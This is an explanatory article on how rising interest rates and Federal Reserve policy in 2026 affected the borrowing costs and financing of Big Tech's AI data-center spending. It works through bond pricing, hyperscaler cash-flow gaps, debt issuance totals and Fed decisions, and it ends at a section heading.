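# How interest rates and Federal Reserve policy came to matter for Big Tech's AI buildout in 2026

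## The June 2026 argument and the basics of borrowing costs

The AI buildout is the construction of data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips where technology companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models and run them for customers. Much of the spending comes from a few American companies that analysts call hyperscalers, namely Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. For years the hyperscalers paid for their capex with cash from their businesses. From late 2025 they also borrowed heavily for it, with much of the money coming from bond sales.

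The price of borrowing depends partly on the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, which steers an overnight interest rate. Rates on longer loans depend on what investors expect the Fed to do and on how much extra return they want for tying up their money. In 2026, the Fed raised its rate in September, and the yield on ten-year US government debt rose above 5%. By then commentators had spent months arguing about whether interest rates had begun to matter for Big Tech, which investors had long treated as immune to them.

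### What commentators argued in June

Kate Rooney said on CNBC in mid-June 2026 that the biggest technology companies were expected to spend about $750 billion on AI that year. Omor Ibne Ehsan built an argument on her broadcast in *Big Tech’s $750 Billion AI Debt Binge*, a 22 June article for the investing site 24/7 Wall St. For a decade, he wrote, hyperscaler shareholders could ignore the Fed because the companies funded their own capital spending and had very strong balance sheets. Now that the companies borrow, he argued, interest rates affect them in two ways. Higher bond yields raise the interest they pay on new debt, and the ten-year Treasury yield sets the rate at which investors discount AI profits expected years from now. He told people saving for retirement to follow that yield and each company's interest expense and refinancing dates, as owners of utilities are normally advised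 to do.

Peter Boockvar, of the investment firm One Point BFG Wealth Partners, said technology shareholders were finding out how it feels to own "old-economy industrial businesses that are capital intensive", as quoted in Briefs Finance's *AI Spending Just Forced Tech Investors To Watch The Bond Market* (2026). (Ehsan quotes a shorter version from Rooney's broadcast and credits it to her.) Earlier in the month, in *Boockvar on Datacenter Buildout*, Boockvar had described Alphabet as "asset light no longer" and gone through its figures. The company's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capex, was about $73 billion in both 2024 and 2025, and he put the expected figure for 2026 at $21 billion. Its long-term debt, including leases, had quadrupled in the year to March, to $90.5 billion, and it was also selling $80 billion of new shares.

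Ehsan overreached when he wrote that most of the $750 billion was coming from the bond market. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley count showing that technology companies worldwide had raised $250 billion in debt markets between January and early June. That is a third of $750 billion, with seven months of the year left, but it covers more borrowers than the handful doing the spending. Boockvar's figures also imply that Alphabet has $21 billion left over after $186 billion of capex, which would mean its operations still cover all of that spending. Debt had become a large source of money for the buildout, but at least for Alphabet it was not yet the main one.

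The argument had been made before June. *High Treasury yields could slow AI boom* (Klement, 2025) warned in September 2025 that rising long-term yields endangered investment in data centers. *How long can AI ignore yields?*, a note Ipek Ozkardeskaya wrote for the Swiss bank Swissquote on 15 May 2026, made nearly the same case that appeared on CNBC five weeks later. She found it curious that the main US share indexes had just hit record highs even though war in the Middle East was pushing up energy prices, inflation and bond yields. By her account, technology shares did well in the last round of Fed rate rises partly because the companies had ample free cash flow and relatively little debt. Investors were now counting on the shares to withstand higher rates again, even though capital spending was using up the companies' cash and leading them to borrow in the bond market.

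Unlike most of the June commentary, her note also considers what happens if the companies respond to higher yields by spending less. She argued that this could be worse for their shares, because share prices already reflect future AI revenue, and a company without enough data centers can't earn it. AI companies also invest in and buy from one another, so spending cuts at one could lead to cuts at others. She also allowed that the war could end, inflation and yields could fall, and shares could rally, which is the outcome she thought investors were betting on.

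### Why rates used to matter so little

The five hyperscalers historically carried substantially less debt relative to total assets than other US companies outside finance, according to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (an institution owned by central banks). They paid for investment out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it pays for capex, so they had little reason to care what lenders charged.

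Some of these companies stood to gain when rates rose, because they earned interest on large cash holdings. At the end of 2021, shortly before the Fed began its last round of increases, Apple held $203 billion of cash and similar assets and Alphabet held $139 billion. MacDailyNews' *Cash-rich Apple to earn $4 billion more on its cash by 2023* (2022), which quotes the financial weekly Barron's, put the extra interest by 2023 at $4 billion for Apple and nearly $3 billion for Alphabet, enough to lift Alphabet's earnings by about 4%. *Relax*, from the investment platform interactive investor, looked at 18 of the largest US companies and found that seven had more cash than debt. It judged higher rates a net benefit for Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta.

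Business investment across the US economy kept rising through 2022 and 2023 while the Fed raised its rate. Menzie Chinn's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* (Econbrowser, 2026) calls this one of the mysteries of recent economic history and notes that the usual explanation is the boom in AI capex. Share prices fell more sharply than Ozkardeskaya's summary suggests. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, lost about a third of its value in 2022 before it recovered. Although the companies' budgets were insulated from the Fed, their shares were exposed to it even when the companies had little debt.

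### How a bond works

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The borrower promises to pay a fixed rate of interest, called the coupon, and to repay the face value on a set date, called the maturity. The yield is the annual return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond until it matures.

In *Fixed Income Investments*, the SEC, the US securities regulator, gives the example of an investor who pays $1,000 for a ten-year bond with a 3% coupon. She receives $30 a year, in two installments of $15, and gets her $1,000 back at the end. Because she paid face value, her yield equals the coupon, 3%.

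A year later market rates have gone up to 4%, and new bonds of the same kind pay $40 a year. Nobody will now give $1,000 for a bond that pays $30, so if she wants to sell she has to cut the price until the old bond also returns 4%. Eighteen half-yearly payments remain. Discounting each of them at 2% per half-year gives the price:

15/1.02 + 15/1.02² + … + 15/1.02¹⁸ + 1,000/1.02¹⁸ ≈ 225 + 700 = $925

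A buyer who pays $925 collects $30 a year and gains $75 when the bond matures, for a combined return of 4% a year. A fall in the bond's price is therefore also a rise in its yield.

How far the price falls depends on how long the bond has left to run. The same rise from 3% to 4% would take less than $10 off the price of a bond with one year to maturity, but about $174 off one with thirty years left. A lender who buys a very long bond to finance a data center therefore takes a much bigger risk on future rates than one who buys a short bond from the same company.

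Bond traders measure yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a move from 3% to 4% is 100 basis points. On $1 billion of debt, one basis point equals $100,000 of interest a year. The chipmaker Nvidia and the rocket and AI company SpaceX each sold $25 billion of bonds in June 2026, according to *AI Is Taking Over The Bond Market Too* (Farran, 2026). On $25 billion of debt, each additional basis point adds $2.5 million of interest a year, and a full percentage point adds $250 million.

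### Treasury yield plus credit spread

Ozkardeskaya's example was an Amazon bond with a 1.5% coupon that matures in June 2030. In mid-May 2026 it yielded about 4.40%, which by the arithmetic above means a price of roughly $895 for each $1,000 of face value. She took this as a sign that borrowing costs were rising for the big technology companies. That is right for any new bond Amazon sells, but its interest cost on this one is fixed. Amazon borrowed $2 billion and owes $30 million a year in interest until 2030, whatever happens to the market price; the loss falls on the investors who hold the bond. Replacing that $2 billion at a 4.40% coupon would cost Amazon $88 million a year. With fixed-rate debt, higher rates affect the borrower only when it sells new bonds or refinances old ones, and companies in the middle of a building boom sell a lot of new bonds.

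The makeup of the original rate is on record. In June 2020 Amazon sold bonds of six maturities on one day, and Amazon's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2020) splits the yield on each into two parts. Investors start from the Treasury yield, which is the annual return on US government debt of a given maturity. They then add a credit spread, the extra yield they want for lending to a company instead of the government. Hence:

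**borrowing cost = Treasury yield + credit spread**

| Amazon bond maturing in | Treasury yield | Credit spread (basis points) | Borrowing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.197% | 25 | 0.447% |
| 2025 | 0.308% | 50 | 0.808% |
| 2027 | 0.505% | 70 | 1.205% |
| 2030 | 0.662% | 85 | 1.512% |
| 2050 | 1.449% | 110 | 2.549% |
| 2060 | 1.449% | 130 | 2.749% |

The longer the loan, the higher the Treasury yield and the spread Amazon paid. The last two rows share a Treasury yield because the government sells no 40-year bond to compare with. On the ten-year bond, due in 2030, the spread was larger than the Treasury yield, which was unusual and happened because government yields were close to zero in 2020.

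By May 2026 the proportions had reversed. Ozkardeskaya put the two-year Treasury yield above 4% in the same week that the Amazon bond, with four years left, yielded 4.40%. Nearly all of that 4.40% must have been Treasury yield. The rise of almost three percentage points in Amazon's borrowing cost over six years came from higher government yields, and hardly at all from lenders' growing doubts about Amazon.

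The two parts can also move in opposite directions. Strong demand for a company's bonds can narrow its spread and offset some of a rise in Treasury yields. If lenders get nervous about a company, it can pay more to borrow even as Treasury yields fall.

### Three claims in one

In June 2026, commentators treated three claims as one: that AI companies had to pay more to borrow, that their projects therefore had to earn more, and that their shares were worth less. Each claim could be true without the others.

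The claim about borrowing costs is the safest. The asset manager PGIM wrote in *Tech Volatility Returns as Rate Outlook Shifts* (2026) that rate increases could raise borrowing costs for the companies spending heavily on AI. Nine of 18 Fed officials had just indicated that they expected at least one increase before the end of the year. A company's borrowing cost is the Treasury yield plus a spread, so it rises if yields rise and spreads don't change. Whether it would rise enough to matter to companies of this size is a separate question.

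A company usually sets a hurdle rate, the lowest expected return at which it will approve a project. Farran argued that a Fed more inclined to raise rates would increase the technology giants' cost of capital and therefore the return their AI investments have to deliver. Chinn's explanation is that companies use their cheapest money first. For the hyperscalers, that was their own cash flow, whose cost had little to do with market rates. Once a company has used up its cash and turns to the bond market, the next project has to return at least the corporate bond yield, so a higher yield rules out projects that it would not have affected before. The conclusion on Econbrowser is only that AI capex "may" be less immune to interest rates than it was. A textbook objection is that the cost of using cash always depended on market rates, because the company could have earned the going rate on Treasuries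 instead. A strict finance department would therefore have raised its hurdle rate in 2022 too. The investment figures for 2022 and 2023 suggest that few did, or that the returns they expected from AI were so high that the hurdle made no difference.

Interest rates affect share prices much as they affect the price of the $925 bond. A share is a claim on future profits, which investors convert into today's money at a discount rate, and a higher rate reduces the value of the most distant profits most. Markets seemed to follow this pattern on 5 June, when a report of 172,000 new US jobs in May, double what forecasters expected, convinced traders that rates would rise. The Nasdaq fell by more than 4% that day and an index of chipmakers by 10%. In The Star's *The AI rally may have finally met its match* (2026), the Reuters columnist Jamie McGeever judged rising rates the most likely thing to end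 the AI rally, though his warning signs also included soaring forecasts of capital spending and a rush of giant stock-market listings. When technology shares dropped again on 23 June, Local 10's *Sharp drops in Big Tech companies pull indexes mostly lower* (2026) attributed the recent slide in AI shares to another worry, that higher rates would slow the economy.

Neither of those explanations depends on how much the companies owe. A higher discount rate lowers the value of even a company with no debt, and a weaker economy hurts its sales. A fall in technology shares on a day when yields jump is therefore poor evidence that borrowing has changed anything. It would be better evidence if the shares of heavy borrowers fell further than those of companies that still fund their own spending.

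## Why spending outgrew cash flow, and how much was borrowed

In 2023 capex took only about 40% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, according to TrendForce's *AI Capital Expenditure Floods the Bond Market* (2026), a July note from the market research firm. After that, their spending grew much faster than their cash flow. Capex rose from $152 billion in 2022 to $408 billion in 2025, and TrendForce estimated that it would take about 94% of operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta exceeded that share, reporting in the autumn of 2026 that they were spending more than their businesses brought in.

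### Where the $750 billion comes from

The $750 billion Rooney cited on CNBC in June is a forecast of capex for 2026. Briefs Finance applies it to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and puts the increase over 2025 at more than 80%. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026), citing Barron's, gives the same figure for those four and Oracle. The size of the increase is easier to confirm than which companies the figure covers, because $750 billion is 84% more than TrendForce's total for 2025.

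The figure was out of date within weeks. In July Alphabet raised its 2026 plan from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, about 60% of it for servers and the rest for data centers and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). Amazon raised its own from $200 billion to $220 billion the same month, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Amazon's total also covers robots and satellites, so not all of it is for AI. By October analysts expected spending of $790 billion for 2026, up from $404 billion in 2025, and $1.2 trillion for 2027, according to Melissa Otto of S&P Global, quoted by Gerut (2026) in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

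Forecasters have consistently underestimated the hyperscalers' spending. At the start of 2025 they expected it to reach $296 billion in 2026, according to *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* (Eufinger and Sakasai, 2026), an analysis from the Spanish business school IESE. By mid-May 2026 their forecast for the year had risen above $690 billion.

### The gap at each company

The table compares 2025 with the latest results for the three companies that publish the clearest figures. Where a company reports only two of the three amounts, the third is calculated by subtraction.

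| Company and period | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Capex ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) | Capex as share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 | 92% |
| Amazon, 12 months to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | 125% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | about 164 | 91.4 | about 73 | 56% |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 121% |
| Meta, third quarter of 2025 | 30.0 | 19.4 | 10.6 | 65% |
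| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 106% |

Amazon was already near the limit in 2025, when it reported free cash flow of $11.2 billion. The table shows its capex net of equipment sales and incentives, so the gross amount was somewhat higher. Free cash flow fell to $1.2 billion in the 12 months to March 2026 (Amazon, 2026) and to negative $42.4 billion in the 12 months to September (Amazon, 2026). Operating cash flow grew by 29% in the year to September, and third-quarter cloud sales rose at their fastest rate in nearly five years. But that growth added $37.6 billion of operating cash flow, while purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion.

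Alphabet's change was more abrupt. In June, Boockvar's figures still put its free cash flow for the year at $21 billion. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* reports that free cash flow was negative that quarter for the first time since the company went public in 2004. The next quarter was worse. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) shows that capex rose every quarter, from $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $51.4 billion a year later. To meet its plan, Alphabet had to spend another $63–73 billion in the last three months of 2026. By then, Boockvar's $21 billion was out of reach, because operating cash flow would have had to roughly double in one quarter.

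A company can report a large profit and run out of cash in the same quarter, which explains the apparent contradiction in the title of Rijo's article. Accountants spread the cost of a server or a building over the years of its use, as a yearly charge called depreciation. Alphabet deducted $8.4 billion of depreciation in calculating its third-quarter profit, while it paid $51.4 billion for new equipment and buildings. Profits will therefore reflect the full cost of the buildout only years after the companies have had to find the money for it.

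At Alphabet, operating cash flow also fell, by 13% from a year earlier, adding to the strain from capex. The main reason was that $17.4 billion went into items such as unpaid customer bills, taxes and inventory. Inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September, while Alphabet was also selling complete systems built around its own AI chips. Without that $17.4 billion outflow, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8 billion. Some of the money may come back when customers pay and the inventory sells. Even so, over the first nine months of 2026 capex more than doubled, while operating cash flow grew by only 13%.

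Meta's shortfall was the smallest of the three. Its capex figure already counts some payments on earlier borrowing because it includes principal repaid on finance leases, as EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) reports for the company's forecast. Meta planned to spend $135–145 billion in 2026, almost double its 2025 total.

Oracle and Microsoft are at opposite ends of the group. Eufinger and Sakasai cite projections that Oracle's capex in 2026 would be about twice its operating cash flow, so roughly half the money would have to come from outside the company. They expected only Microsoft to have much cash flow left after capex. They expected Alphabet and Meta to have a little left, but neither did in the third quarter.

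### What the companies sold to fill it

From 2020 to 2024 the hyperscalers sold an average of about $28 billion of bonds a year, according to dwealth.news' *The AI Investment Story Moves from Equity to Debt*. In 2025 they sold $121 billion of US bonds, according to a Bank of America count cited in Liyanage's *AI Bond Market Boom Rattles Tech Investors* (2026). Eufinger and Sakasai put the 2025 total at $109 billion, up from $20 billion in 2024, with about $90 billion of it sold in the last four months. Oracle sold $18 billion in September, Meta $30 billion on a single day in October, and Alphabet $25 billion in November.

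*Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026), published at the end of November, gives the most complete breakdown by company for 2026. Matt Brill runs North American investment-grade credit at Invesco, an asset manager that buys bonds of this kind.

| Company | Bonds in US dollars ($bn) | Bonds in other currencies ($bn) | Total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63 | 36 | 99 |
| Alphabet | 45 | 35 | 80 |
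| Meta | 25 | – | 25 |
| Oracle | 25 | – | 25 |
| Microsoft | – | – | 0 |
| **Sum** | **158** | **71** | **229** |

The sum is nearly twice Bank of America's figure for 2025, which covers only US bonds. The $158 billion raised in dollars is about 30% more than that figure. Much of the growth in 2026 came from bonds sold abroad, in euros, pounds, yen, Swiss francs and Canadian dollars. TrendForce explains that selling in several currencies lets the companies reach more investors and leaves less debt for the dollar market to absorb. Amazon's C$14 billion sale in June was the largest corporate bond sale in Canada up to that time.

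The table understates Oracle's borrowing because its large debt sales began earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More* (2026) counts $43 billion of Oracle debt since September 2025, which matches Brill's $25 billion plus the $18 billion from that September. Oracle was also planning to raise another $40 billion, half of it by selling shares.

Most of the new bonds run for five years or longer. In February 2026 Alphabet sold a 100-year bond, the first from a technology company in decades (Gerut 2026, *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’*). The usual buyers of very long bonds are life insurers and company pension funds, which owe payments decades ahead.

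Alphabet also sold shares. The $80 billion sale that Boockvar described in June brought in $84.8 billion, including $10 billion from the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). That is more than Alphabet raised from bonds in the first eleven months of the year. New shares pay no interest and never have to be repaid, but they divide the company's future profits among more owners. Alphabet bought back $62 billion of its own shares in 2024 and $46 billion in 2025, according to Boockvar. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought back none. Stopping buybacks frees up cash for data centers without borrowing, and the change doesn't appear in free cash flow.

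The bond sales seem to have slowed after the summer. TrendForce counted $244 billion of bonds sold worldwide by 9 July by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX. Without the $25 billion that Nvidia and SpaceX each sold in June, the total for the other four was about $194 billion, only $35 billion less than Brill's total almost five months later. The two totals may have been counted differently, and Alphabet had just raised a lot of money from shareholders, so the apparent slowdown is weak evidence that higher yields discouraged the companies from borrowing.

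Brill is relaxed about the debt. He writes that since the end of 2024, the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion, while their yearly EBITDA (profit before interest, tax and depreciation) has grown by $323 billion. Lenders routinely compare debt with EBITDA, and the growth in EBITDA shows that the companies are earning more. But EBITDA leaves out both capex and depreciation, so it excludes the spending that the companies are borrowing to fund.

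### Borrowing that stays off the balance sheet

Brill's totals leave out data centers that technology companies finance by having another company borrow the money. The technology company and an investment firm set up a separate company, known as a special-purpose vehicle. The vehicle borrows from private lenders, builds the data center and leases it to the technology company, which owes rent but not the debt itself. Meta is funding Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana, with $27 billion of private credit through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. Eufinger and Sakasai put the hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet financing at roughly $65 billion, including Oracle's packages for sites in Texas and Wisconsin.

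Totals that include what the companies have promised to pay are much higher. In February 2026 the rating agency Moody's found $662 billion of data center leases that had not yet started. Moody's later counted $1.2 trillion of off-balance-sheet deals, including more than $820 billion for data centers still under construction, according to *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever* (Ma, 2026). Ma also reports that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found $1.65 trillion of "hidden debt" at five US technology companies, eight times the amount four years earlier. Nikkei's total can include long-term orders for chips and servers as well as leases. Alphabet's October filing lists a still broader set of future commitments, which *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts at $1.08 trillion for that company alone.

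The companies disclose these commitments in the notes to their accounts, and much of the total will move onto their balance sheets as the data centers open. Not all of it is debt. TrendForce points out that the reported lease commitments may cover offices and warehouses, and that some contracts allow the tenant to leave. Nikkei compares the commitments with $1.35 trillion of debt on the companies' books, but Gerut put the five hyperscalers' balance-sheet debt at roughly $420 billion in March, so Nikkei must be counting much more than bonds and loans. Moody's $1.2 trillion is probably the most useful total, because the agency counts obligations that it considers equivalent to debt. Adding it to the bond sales would still be a mistake, because the bonds brought in cash during 2026, while the leases are payments due over many years.

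### Why the totals disagree

By the autumn, some published totals for AI borrowing were more than twice Brill's, including one in AFP's *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), published in The Straits Times. The totals differ mostly because they count different borrowers. Universal Asset Owners' *Who Gets Crowded Out When Big Tech Borrows a Trillion* (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's forecasts, which give one total for the hyperscalers and another for AI as a whole.

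| Total | Who counted | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $229 billion | Brill | Bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle | January to November 2026 |
| $225 billion | S&P Global | Bonds of hyperscalers and related companies such as Nvidia | To mid-2026 |
| $302 billion | S&P Global Market Intelligence | Bonds and new shares of the five hyperscalers | To 22 July 2026 |
| $489 billion | Goldman Sachs | AI-related bonds and loans worldwide | To late July 2026 |
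| About $500 billion | AFP | Borrowing by the technology sector | January to September 2026 |
| $250–300 billion | Morgan Stanley (forecast) | Debt of hyperscalers and their joint ventures | All of 2026 |
| About $570 billion | Morgan Stanley (forecast) | AI-related debt worldwide | All of 2026 |

Estimates of AI borrowing depend on which borrowers and types of debt they include. In Morgan Stanley's two forecasts, the hyperscalers and their joint ventures account for about half of all AI-related debt. Chipmakers, neoclouds (smaller companies that rent out AI computing) and other borrowers account for the rest. Goldman, which counts loans as well as bonds, found $322 billion of AI-related debt in 2025, compared with the $109–121 billion of bonds the hyperscalers sold that year.

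AFP's total is the least reliable. Its report names Microsoft among the companies raising debt "hand over fist", but Brill, who buys such bonds professionally, writes that Microsoft was the only hyperscaler that issued none. The report also describes the sector's borrowing in 2024 as next to nothing, although the hyperscalers alone sold about $20 billion of bonds that year. Some totals also cover more than one year. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg count of more than $300 billion of bonds sold by Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle since January 2025. That count agrees well with the others after the 2025 sales are subtracted.

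Two forecasts of $1.2 trillion for 2027 measure different things. Otto's is for capex, while a Goldman forecast reported by AFP is for borrowing by the technology sector. Goldman expects debt to fund more than a third of the hyperscalers' AI spending by 2027, not all of it, according to Axios' *America's capital crunch* (2026). A third of $1.2 trillion is $400 billion, so on these figures most of the borrowing would have to come from other companies.

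Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about negative $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, with borrowing needs starting to fall in 2028. This forecast depends on EBITDA growing by 30% a year while capex growth slows. The record of capex forecasts since 2025 is a reason to doubt that capex growth will slow.

### Does most of the money come from bonds?

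Ehsan's headline calls the $750 billion a debt binge, but the sentence he quotes from Rooney is about how much the companies will spend. The claim that most of the money comes from the bond market appears after the quotation ends. Morgan Stanley's count through early June already made that claim doubtful, and figures for most of the year now allow a better test.

Brill's $229 billion is 31% of $750 billion and 29% of the later $790 billion. Adding Alphabet's share sale raises the outside money to about $314 billion, or 40% of the $790 billion. Bonds would have reached half only if bond sales had kept up the pace that S&P Global projected in July, $400 billion for the full year. Even that total includes companies such as Nvidia, whose bonds don't pay for the hyperscalers' capex.

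The cash flow figures also support this. Operating cash flow covered 80% of Amazon's capex in the 12 months to September, and 82% of Alphabet's and 94% of Meta's in the third quarter. Ehsan's statement is close to true only for Oracle, where the share was about half. The companies have also raised more than they needed to cover the shortfall so far. Alphabet's capex exceeded its operating cash flow by only about $5 billion over the first nine months of 2026, a small fraction of what it raised by selling bonds and new shares. Much of that money was presumably for future spending, which Gerut puts at $300 billion in 2027.

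Ehsan's argument is stronger for the buildout as a whole than for the hyperscalers' own capex. When a financing vehicle like Hyperion's borrows to build a data center, the construction cost may never be included in the $750 billion, and the debt isn't included either. Counting such projects would raise the share of spending paid for with debt, but it is hard to tell by how much because total spending would rise too.

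He is also closer to the truth about the most recent increases in spending. In the year to September, growth in Amazon's operating cash flow covered only 40% of the growth in its capex. Amazon had to fund the other 60% with money it used to keep or with outside funding. Alphabet's third-quarter capex rose by $27 billion from a year earlier, while its operating cash flow fell by $6 billion. If companies use their cheapest money first, as Chinn argues, this added spending makes the bond yield a factor in the decision to build.

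## How Fed decisions reach long-term yields

When a hyperscaler decides whether to build, it weighs a long-term bond yield, which the Fed doesn't set. The Fed steers the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans, by announcing a target range. Bonds that pay for data centers often run for ten to forty years, so a Fed decision changes what Amazon or Oracle pays on a new bond only if it changes the yields on Treasuries of similar length. In 2026 the Fed's rate and those yields often moved separately. From mid-June to the end of September, the ten-year yield rose about three times as much as the Fed's rate. In October the yield fell by nearly half that increase, while the Fed's rate stayed the same.

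### Expected short rates and the term premium

Suppose an investor wants to lend to the government for ten years. She can buy a ten-year Treasury. Or she can buy a three-month Treasury bill, whose yield stays close to the Fed's rate, and replace it every three months for ten years. She will choose the long bond only if it pays at least what she expects to average on the bills. Usually she will want something more, because the bond's price could fall before she sells it, as happened with the $925 bond, and because unexpected inflation would eat into its fixed payments. That extra yield is the term premium. Leaving out compounding:

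**ten-year yield ≈ average short rate expected over ten years + term premium**

If the short rate is 3.75%, investors expect it to stay there, and the term premium is 0.75 percentage points, the ten-year yield is 4.50%. Each later row of the table changes either the expected path of short rates or the term premium, but not both.

| What happens | Average expected short rate | Term premium | Ten-year yield |
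|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.75% | 0.75 | 4.50% |
| Fed raises to 4.00%; investors expect a return to 3.75% after two years | 3.80% | 0.75 | 4.55% |
| Fed raises to 4.00%; investors expect 4.25% from the second year on | 4.23% | 0.75 | 4.98% |
| Fed does nothing; investors demand a higher premium | 3.75% | 1.15 | 4.90% |
| Fed raises to 4.25%; investors expect a slowdown and a rate of 3.25% after two years | 3.45% | 0.75 | 4.20% |

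A quarter-point Fed rate rise that investors expect to last two years adds 5 basis points to the ten-year yield. The same rise adds 48 basis points if they see it as the start of a lasting move to 4.25%. If they expect two rises to lead to a slowdown and one percentage point of cuts, the ten-year yield falls even while the Fed is raising rates. The yield can also climb by 40 basis points with no change in what investors expect from the Fed.

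The two parts are hard to separate in practice because nobody can observe expectations directly. In late July 2026, market prices implied one rise by September and another by the end of March 2027. The median respondent to a Fed survey expected no change in 2026 or 2027 and then a cut in early 2028, according to the July minutes from the Federal Reserve (2026). The ten-year yield was roughly 4.75% at the time. If the Fed's rate followed the market's path and then stayed put, it would average about 4.1% over the decade, which leaves a term premium of around 0.65 points. If it followed the survey's path, the average would be nearer 3.4% and the premium about twice as large. Both measures can be sound, because a forecaster whose best guess is no change may still see a serious risk of several rises, and market prices include that risk.

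### What the Fed did and what yields did

In January, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept its target range at 3.50–3.75%, where it had been since December 2025. Its statement still mentioned "the extent and timing of additional adjustments" to the rate. Such hints about future decisions are called forward guidance. At Kevin Warsh's first meeting as chair, on 16–17 June, the rate-setting committee voted 12–0 to hold the range again. But Newsquawk told traders in *Fed keeps rates on hold as expected at 3.50-3.75%* that the guidance had gone completely. In its new statement of a few short paragraphs, the Federal Reserve (2026) promised to "deliver price stability" without hinting at how or when.

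Forward guidance gives investors a path of short-term rates to average. Without it, they have to infer the path from economic data, speeches and votes. Warsh's committee still published officials' own rate projections in June, and half of them showed a rise by the end of the year.

On 29 July three members of the Fed's rate-setting committee, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, wanted an immediate quarter-point rise but were outvoted 9–3 (Federal Reserve, 2026). On 16 September all 12 members voted to raise the range to 3.75–4.00%. It was the first rise in three years, and the Fed expected no cuts through 2027 (Roytburg, *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*, 2026). The committee held the rate on 28 October, when Hammack and Lisa Cook dissented in favor of another rise. The majority wanted more information before deciding how to bring inflation down (Morningstar, *Text of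 Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Fed's target range | Ten-year Treasury yield |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | 3.50–3.75% | 4.03% |
| Mid-June | 3.50–3.75% | about 4.55% |
| 30 September | 3.75–4.00% | 5.29% |
| 30 October | 3.75–4.00% | 4.94% |
| 5 November | 3.75–4.00% | 4.84% |
| 13 November | 3.75–4.00% | 5.15% |
| 27 November | 3.75–4.00% | 4.94% |
| 4 December | 3.75–4.00% | 5.02% |

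The first two yields come from sites that republish federal data, YCharts' *10 Year Treasury Rate* (2026) and Rimrock Macro's *10-Year Treasury* (2026). The next two are official Treasury figures in EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026). U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026) explains that officials read the ten-year yield off a curve fitted to bid prices from about 3:30 each afternoon, so they can give a figure even on days when no Treasury has exactly ten years left. News reports usually quote market prices instead, so a difference of a basis point or two between sources is not significant.

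Between mid-June and 30 September, the Fed's rate rose by 25 basis points and the ten-year yield by 74. Most of the increase in yields, roughly 60 basis points, came before the Fed raised its rate. The Fed official who manages its market operations told the committee that Treasury yields rose by 25 to 30 basis points between the June and July meetings and by about 35 more before the September meeting, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Investors placed high odds on a September rise, so long-term bond prices already reflected much of its effect by the day of the vote.

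One quarter-point rise and the expectation of a few more could explain a 74-basis-point increase in the ten-year yield only if investors expected the rises to last. For expectations alone to explain the increase, investors would have to expect the short rate to average 0.74 percentage points higher over the whole decade, which means about three quarter-point rises that the Fed never reverses. Yields at maturities of two to ten years rose by similar amounts before the September meeting, whereas the expectation of a couple of temporary rises would have raised the two-year yield much more than the ten-year. That pattern fits a lasting change in expected rates, a higher term premium, or both. The Fed's market manager attributed part of the increase to the expected path of policy and to strong economic data, and reported that market commentary also pointed to higher term premiums, but he did not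 say how much each contributed.

In October the ten-year yield fell by 35 basis points while the Fed left its rate unchanged. If lenders asked for the same spread over Treasuries, a company that sold $25 billion of ten-year bonds at the end of that month instead of at the start would save $87.5 million a year in interest. A quarter-point Fed rise, passed on in full to the bonds' yield, would add $62.5 million a year, so the timing of the sale could matter more to such a borrower than the Fed's decision.

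Yields on longer bonds moved in much the same way, but from a higher level. The 30-year yield, the base for 30- and 40-year bonds, fell from 5.64% to 5.31% in October. By 3 December it had risen to 5.42%, according to Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026), a Chinese report on the Treasury market.

### Why long yields fell before an expected rise

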